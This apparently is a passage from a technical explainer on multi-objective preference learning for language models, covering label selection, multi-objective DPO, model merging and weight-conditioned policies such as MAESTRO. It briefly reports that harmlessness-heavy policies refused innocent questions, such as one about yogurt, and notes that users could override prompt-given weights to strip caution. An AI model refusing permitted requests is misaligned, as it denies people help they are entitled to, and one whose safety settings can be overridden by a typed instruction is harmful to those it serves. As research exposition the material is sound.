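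In tests with simulated users, responses based on AMPLe's estimates won 75.7% of comparisons with responses based on the same update but random questions. With the Bradley–Terry update, responses based on actively selected questions won only 47.6% of comparisons with those based on random questions. Active selection therefore helped only when the update used the answers properly.

For summaries with four attributes, AMPLe's estimates converged within 20 questions when users made no errors and within 40 when they made some. These numbers are far below OGC-DPO's 1,800 labels because AMPLe starts with the reward functions and learns only four weights, which sum to one. Oh and colleagues prove that AMPLe's estimates converge, but not how quickly.

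### Comparing a few settings instead of whole policies

Some designers need to choose only a few numbers. For example, an exoskeleton's gait can depend on five settings, including step length and foot clearance. Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for good settings by asking people to compare them, and uses the answers so far to maintain a probability distribution over their possible preferences.

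Dueling-Thompson sampling, a method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), draws one plausible set of preferences from this distribution. It then selects the option with the highest average chance of winning under that draw as one of the two to compare next. The draws vary while the answers leave a lot undecided, so the search explores. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the search concentrates on good options.

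Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, extend this approach to several hidden objectives. For each comparison, their method draws random weights $w_j$ and two plausible versions of the objectives $f_j$. For each version, it finds the setting $x$ with the highest value of

$$\min_j w_j f_j(x) + \rho \sum_j w_j f_j(x)$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant. The person then says which of the two settings is better on each objective.

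Ranking policies by the lower of their weighted scores lets the search reach parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss. For example, no weighted sum selected the robot policy that scores 8 on speed and 5 on energy. With weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on energy, its lower weighted score is 3.0, compared with 2.8 for M and 1.2 for F, so this rule selects it.

On six simulated problems with two to four objectives, the method found the best set of trade-offs, measured by hypervolume, on four and tied for best on a fifth. Several rivals had mixed results because they were adapted from methods that observe the objectives directly. One of them did worse than random choice overall, and Astudillo and colleagues prove that it can fail to find the front even with unlimited questions. Unlike random choice, an active method can get stuck asking about an unpromising region.

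In their experiments, Astudillo and colleagues counted comparisons between two settings, with one label per hidden objective for each comparison. The driving problem used 110 comparisons on four objectives, or 440 labels. The exoskeleton simulator measures energy use, so only comfort needed labels, and 112 were enough for the whole search. A program supplied the answers in both cases. They also prove that a slightly modified version of their method eventually identifies the whole Pareto front of a finite list of settings, but they don't say how many questions this takes.

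### Should the designer discard conflicting pairs?

Vu and colleagues cite several earlier methods that train only on pairs where the objectives agree, or that construct new responses on which they agree. The case for leaving out conflicting pairs is that their labels work against each other. If the helpfulness label favours one response and the harmlessness label the other, they push the policy by $q - 1$ and $q$. At $q = 0.5$ these pushes cancel, so the designer has paid for two labels that together don't change the policy.

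But in the remaining, easy pairs, one response is at least as good as the other on every objective, so these pairs contain no direct evidence about how to trade one objective against another. Vu and colleagues point out that a conflicting pair also guarantees a gap between $q$ and at least one predicted label, which the learner can act on. If the predicted labels are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, no single value of $q$ can match both, and at least one label differs from $q$ by 0.35 or more.

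They tested this by excluding conflicting pairs from OGC-DPO's selection and spending the same budget on the remaining pairs. The average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest drops were for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B on the two-objective data, where conflicting pairs normally made up 50% to 60% of those selected. On HelpSteer, which has five objectives, conflicting pairs made up 58% to 80%, so discarding them would leave few pairs to choose from.

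Part of the drop may come from having fewer pairs to choose from. Removing the same number of candidates at random would have shown how much. The test also used the reward models' true scores to identify conflicts, and a designer cannot see those scores before paying for labels.

Shirali and colleagues' method still learns from the occasional unanimous answers on conflicting pairs. The filter in the OGC-DPO experiment loses that evidence because it removes the pairs themselves. Shirali and colleagues' theorem about ignoring split labels therefore supports discarding pairs less than it seems to.

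However, not every conflict is worth labelling, as the reward models' disagreement over two short refusals showed. Vu and colleagues also compare two pairs of replies to a request for a politician's home address. In the first pair, a reply that gives an address scores 10 points higher on helpfulness than a refusal and 45 points lower on harmlessness. The second pair consists of two refusals with the same ending, which differ by −0.25 points on helpfulness and 2.69 on harmlessness. OGC-DPO's score barely distinguishes the two pairs. With accurate estimators and $q = 0.5$, the harmlessness query has a gap of 0.50 for the first pair and 0.44 for the second, so only novelty could keep the learner from using labels on the two refusals.

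The labels also don't show how large each difference is. When somebody asks for help with a phishing website, a refusal that suggests a legitimate alternative scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. The average of the two scores favours the reply with the alternative. But annotators would agree almost unanimously about which reply is more helpful and which is more harmless, so the labels record one clear win for each.

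Graded answers would help with both problems. On a scale like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, an annotator could mark the two refusals as nearly equal, and the reply with the alternative as much more helpful but only slightly less safe. The designer could then drop pairs with negligible differences and keep those that show a real trade-off. The designer would still have to decide how much safety to give up for a given gain in helpfulness.

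## Serving many trade-offs from one set of labels

A designer with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can decide later how much safety to give up for helpfulness. A label that records which response is more helpful stays valid whatever weight helpfulness is given, so the designer can use the same labels to train a cautious policy, a forthcoming one or anything in between.

One set of overall verdicts cannot serve many trade-offs, because the annotator has already weighed the objectives. Suppose a designer wants 11 weightings of two objectives and needs labels on 10,000 pairs. Collecting an overall verdict on every pair under each weighting takes 110,000 labels. Asking about each objective separately takes only 20,000, and those labels can be reused for a twelfth weighting.

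The designer still has to pay for labels on every objective and for the computing that turns a weighting into a policy, and somebody still has to choose the weights. The labels also have to cover the kinds of answers that all the policies write. A policy trained almost entirely for harmlessness may write answers unlike any in the labelled pairs, and the reward models are unreliable on such answers.

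### A separate policy for each weighting

The most direct method trains one policy per weighting. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced a way to do this without reinforcement learning, called multi-objective DPO. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for the weighted reward satisfies, for any two responses to a prompt,

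$$\beta d = w\,\Delta r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has shifted towards the first response, compared with the reference model, and each $\Delta r$ is a reward gap. Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d-(1-w)\,m\big)\right)\right]$$

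The average is over the helpfulness labels, with the more helpful response first in each pair. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two responses' harmlessness scores, which come from a reward model fitted to the harmlessness labels. When $w = 1$, the margin term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Suppose 88% of annotators find response A more helpful than B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, and A scores 1 lower on harmlessness. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, training moves $\beta d$ towards $2w-(1-w) = 3w-1$. When $w = 0.8$, this target is 1.4, so the policy shifts towards A. When $w = 0.2$, it is −0.4, so the policy shifts towards B, even though the labels are the same. The direction changes at $w = 1/3$.

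The designer can reverse an objective by changing the sign of the margin. Tsoi and Dönmez used one set of verbosity labels to train for longer answers and for shorter ones. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and the rule against repetition in place, answers averaged 210 words after training for length and 33 after training for brevity, compared with 88 for the starting model.

In theory, multi-objective DPO finds the same policies as running RLHF on the weighted reward. The original experiments covered at most three objectives and did not include multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning. Each new weighting needs another training run, but the results take little storage because developers usually train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original model unchanged.

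### Blending trained policies

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training only one policy per objective and producing the others by averaging. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two trained networks, the policy for weight $w$ has the parameters

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_1 + (1-w)\,\theta_2$$

A parameter that is 0.2 in the first network and 0.6 in the second becomes 0.3 when the first network's weight, $w$, is 0.75. Two training runs can therefore produce networks for any number of weightings.

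The KL penalty gives some reason to expect this to work. Because the best policy multiplies reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for two rewards determine the best policy for their weighted sum:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)^{w}\;\pi_2(y\mid x)^{1-w}$$

If one model is trained for each objective, the log-probabilities of the model for a weighted combination of the objectives are the weighted average of theirs, apart from a constant for each prompt. Multi-objective decoding approximates this by mixing the models' predictions at every step of generation, so all of them must run at once. Averaging the models' parameters instead leaves only one model to run, but it gives the right mixture only if log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the parameters.

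Averaging the parameters of two networks can plausibly give a useful network if both have changed only slightly from a shared starting point. In a toy network whose output is the product of two parameters, both starting at 2, one training run might end at (2.2, 2) and another at (2, 2.2). Both networks then output 4.4, and averaging their parameters gives a network that outputs 4.41. But networks with parameters (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both output 4, and averaging their parameters gives a network that outputs 0. Large networks also have many parameter settings that produce the same behaviour, and the average of two such settings may produce nothing useful.

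### Reusing trained language models

Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well a few trained models can substitute for models trained at other weights. Using PKU-SafeRLHF and a 7-billion-parameter model, they trained policies at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the five midpoints between these weights, they compared training a new model, using the nearest existing one, and merging the adapters of the two neighbours. The two neighbours were always equally near, so they used the one with the lower weight as the nearest model.

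Each cell in the table gives the average helpfulness score (higher is better), then the average harm score (lower is better). The scores come from two public reward models.

| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Neighbours merged | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | −2.24, −2.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | 0.99, 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | 2.42, 5.82 |
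| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | 4.47, 9.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | 5.80, 11.76 |

Excluding results for the target of 0.5, the merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harm. The nearest models' scores differed by 1.06 and 2.32. With only three trained models to choose from, at 0, 0.5 and 1, these differences grew to 2.01 and 2.79. For comparison, the six trained models' scores span about 11 points on helpfulness and 16 on harm.

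Neither merging models nor using the nearest model consistently matched direct training. Merging was almost exact at 0.5, but its helpfulness score was off by 2.06 at 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez could not detect a difference from the directly trained model in five of ten comparisons for the merged model and two of ten for the nearest model.

However, at weights of 0.7 and 0.9, the nearest model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that exact weight. At 0.9, the merged model gained 2.06 points of helpfulness but also 0.45 points of harm. The directly trained models are a doubtful standard because each comes from a single run. A second run at the same weight might have differed from the first by as much as the merged model did.

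The rule for breaking ties also matters. The worst miss in the study, 4.9 points of harm at a target of 0.1, came from choosing the model at 0. The model at 0.2 was equally near and would have missed by only 0.43 points. A designer can avoid such misses by using measured scores to choose among trained models, which Tsoi and Dönmez suggest as a next step.

### Where blending fails

Adikari and colleagues tried the same averaging in simulated control. On Cheetah, they trained two policies from the same initial parameters, one on each scripted annotator's learned reward, and then blended them. The speed and effort scores in the table are calculated from the two returns, as they were earlier for this task.

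| Share of the second policy | First annotator's return | Second annotator's return | Speed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 | 4,030 | −210 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 | 1,820 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 | 1,460 | −150 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 | 1,600 | −150 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 | 4,190 | −210 |

Both annotators lose about two thirds of their return between a share of 0.2 and the midpoint, whereas a compromise should leave one of them better off. The robot's speed score falls by 64% while its effort falls by only 30%, so the blend makes it run worse rather than more calmly.

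Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only while the models stay in a connected region of good parameters, as fine-tuned language models often do. The two robot policies started from the same untrained network, so each had to learn to run from scratch, and nothing in their training penalized moving far from the start. Language model fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write, and the KL penalty keeps the trained versions close to it. Blending two robot policies fine-tuned from one that could already run would be a good test of this explanation.

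### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A designer can also train a single policy that receives the weights along with the prompt, as Yang and colleagues did for control tasks in 2019. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this ability to change behaviour with the user's stated preferences "controllability", and reserves "alignment" for training towards one fixed preference. Another example, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), trains several adapters jointly.

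Such a policy must be trained on many weightings, and the designer must decide how often to use each one. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the best choice depends on the objectives. Of three fixed ways of drawing the weights, concentrating on nearly equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

Training for the average over weightings can also reduce performance on rare ones. If a change raises the score by 1 point on 90% of the weightings and lowers it by 1 point on the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8 points, so training makes the change.

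Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix of weightings during training. Its aim is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\alpha\;\mathbb E_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $J_w$ is the policy's weighted return when it receives the weights $w$. The Dirichlet distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$, produces random weights that sum to one, and $\alpha$ controls where they concentrate. With two objectives, $\alpha = (1,1)$ makes all weightings equally likely, $(5,5)$ favours the middle and $(0.5,0.5)$ the ends. Each round works as follows:

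1. The learner draws weights for 8 prompts and writes them in front as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."
2. The policy answers, and a reward model for each objective scores the answers. The learner converts each score into a smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate.
3. It changes $\alpha$ to make weightings with low weighted ranks more likely.
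4. It draws new weights for 64 prompts and trains the policy on the weighted reward.

When somebody asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the trained policy listed deer, ducks and larger game if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it added advice about laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

### What MAESTRO gains

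Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of assistant prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on the TL;DR summaries. They compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. Bone Soups blends policies that were each trained on a mixture of the objectives. Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt. Panacea builds the objectives' weights into the adapter and trains on a fixed mix of weightings.

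The table covers harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, with scores averaged over five runs. The average and lowest scores are weighted rewards across the 11 weightings the researchers requested. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.

| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
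| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume is about five times its own standard deviation, and its lead on humour and helpfulness is larger (8.87 against 6.98). On summaries, the two methods have nearly the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), and MAESTRO ranks third on the average score.

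Running RLHF separately for all 11 weightings took 102 GPU-hours, or 9.3 per run. MAESTRO therefore takes about as much GPU time as one ordinary run. Its policies matched or beat the 11 specialized ones. This is surprising because a policy trained for a single weighting could in principle do at least as well on that weighting. The specialized policies had probably not reached their best when training ended.

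These savings are all in computation. Every method used the same existing reward models, and a designer without them would first have to buy labels on each objective. Errors in those models also affect every policy that relies on them. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness model rewarded such refusals. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that were not used in training, MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but these refusals no longer scored highly.

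Some evidence suggests that the policy learns to follow weights in general. A policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness also responded to instructions about humour and helpfulness, and covered most of the range of trade-offs. The untrained model hardly reacted to the same instructions. But helpfulness appears in both pairs, so only humour was new.

Aiming to raise the lowest score may not favour a robot that follows the weights over one that ignores them. A perfectly steerable delivery robot runs F, M or S as the weights require, and scores 7 at equal weights and up to 10 at the extremes. A robot that ignores the weights and always runs M scores 7 everywhere, so both have the same lowest score. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between a policy's best and worst scores can also be small because the policy ignores the stated weights. The two robots do differ in their average score,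 which over 11 evenly spaced weightings is 8.3 for the steerable robot and 7 for the other.

A low score also does not always mean that the robot can improve. Suppose the steerable robot scored only 8 when speed had all the weight, 2 points short of the best possible. The method would still favour training at equal weights, where the robot scores 7 and cannot do better. Using the shortfall instead of the score would fix this, but the designer would need to know the best possible score for every weighting, which takes the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues describe their rule for changing the weightings as a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

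In one test, with a different reward model for summaries, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at all weights. Training separately for each weighting produced only slightly more variety, so Lee and colleagues conclude that there was little trade-off between the two objectives. A designer who saw only MAESTRO's answers could not tell whether they were similar for this reason or because the policy had failed to learn to follow the weights.

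### Choosing the weights afterwards

A weight is a poor guide to what a user will get, regardless of how the policies are trained. In Tsoi and Dönmez's study, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.3 to 0.5 in direct training added 2.2 points of helpfulness and 2.4 of harm. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 added only 0.1 points of helpfulness but 2.6 of harm. Users can choose better from measured scores or sample answers than from weights, and a few comparisons can be enough to find the setting a person prefers.

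Many users may not need a continuous setting. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) considers compact portfolios, which are small sets of policies meant to serve many preferences. In the delivery robot example, if M is the only policy, someone who cares only about speed gets 7 instead of 10. Offering F and S instead leaves nobody more than 1 point short, and adding M to them removes the shortfall.

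Perhaps some settings should not be available. In Tsoi and Dönmez's study, the harm score rose from −2.4 to 13.2 as the helpfulness weight increased from 0 to 1, so anyone who controls the weight can also remove most of the model's caution. Tsoi and Dönmez call the choice of which trade-offs to offer a governance question.

### When everyone must get the same answer

A public benefits office might use a chatbot to explain who qualifies for support. Some people want short answers, and others want every exception spelled out. The office cannot let each person choose, because two people who ask the same question must get the same answer. It therefore needs one compromise policy, even if the labels could support many.

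One set of labels still helps the office choose, because the office can use it to train several policies, show the public how each would answer real questions, and change its mind later without asking annotators again. But if three candidate policies give the two groups scores of (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4), the office still has to choose a welfare function to decide between them, and collecting more labels won't settle which one to use.

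The office would also have to stop people from changing the weights. If the policy takes the weights from the prompt, as in MAESTRO, somebody might be able to override them by typing a different instruction. A separate policy trained for the chosen weights has no weight setting to override.

A more serious difficulty is that changing the weights may not produce the compromise the office needs. Suppose answer A gives the two groups rewards of 1 and 0, C gives them 0 and 1, and B gives each 0.45. For any weights that sum to 1, either A or C has a weighted reward of at least 0.5, so B, at 0.45, never comes first. With equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the best policy under the KL penalty gives A and C 38% of the time each and B 23%. People with the same question would get different answers at random, which the office has to avoid.

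Multi-objective DPO, rewarded soups and MAESTRO are all designed to optimize weighted sums, so they share this limit. The office could instead use the same two reward models to score each answer by the reward of the worse-off group. A and C then score 0 and B scores 0.45, and the best policy gives B about 98% of the time. This requires no new comparisons, but the office still needs a zero point for each group's reward.
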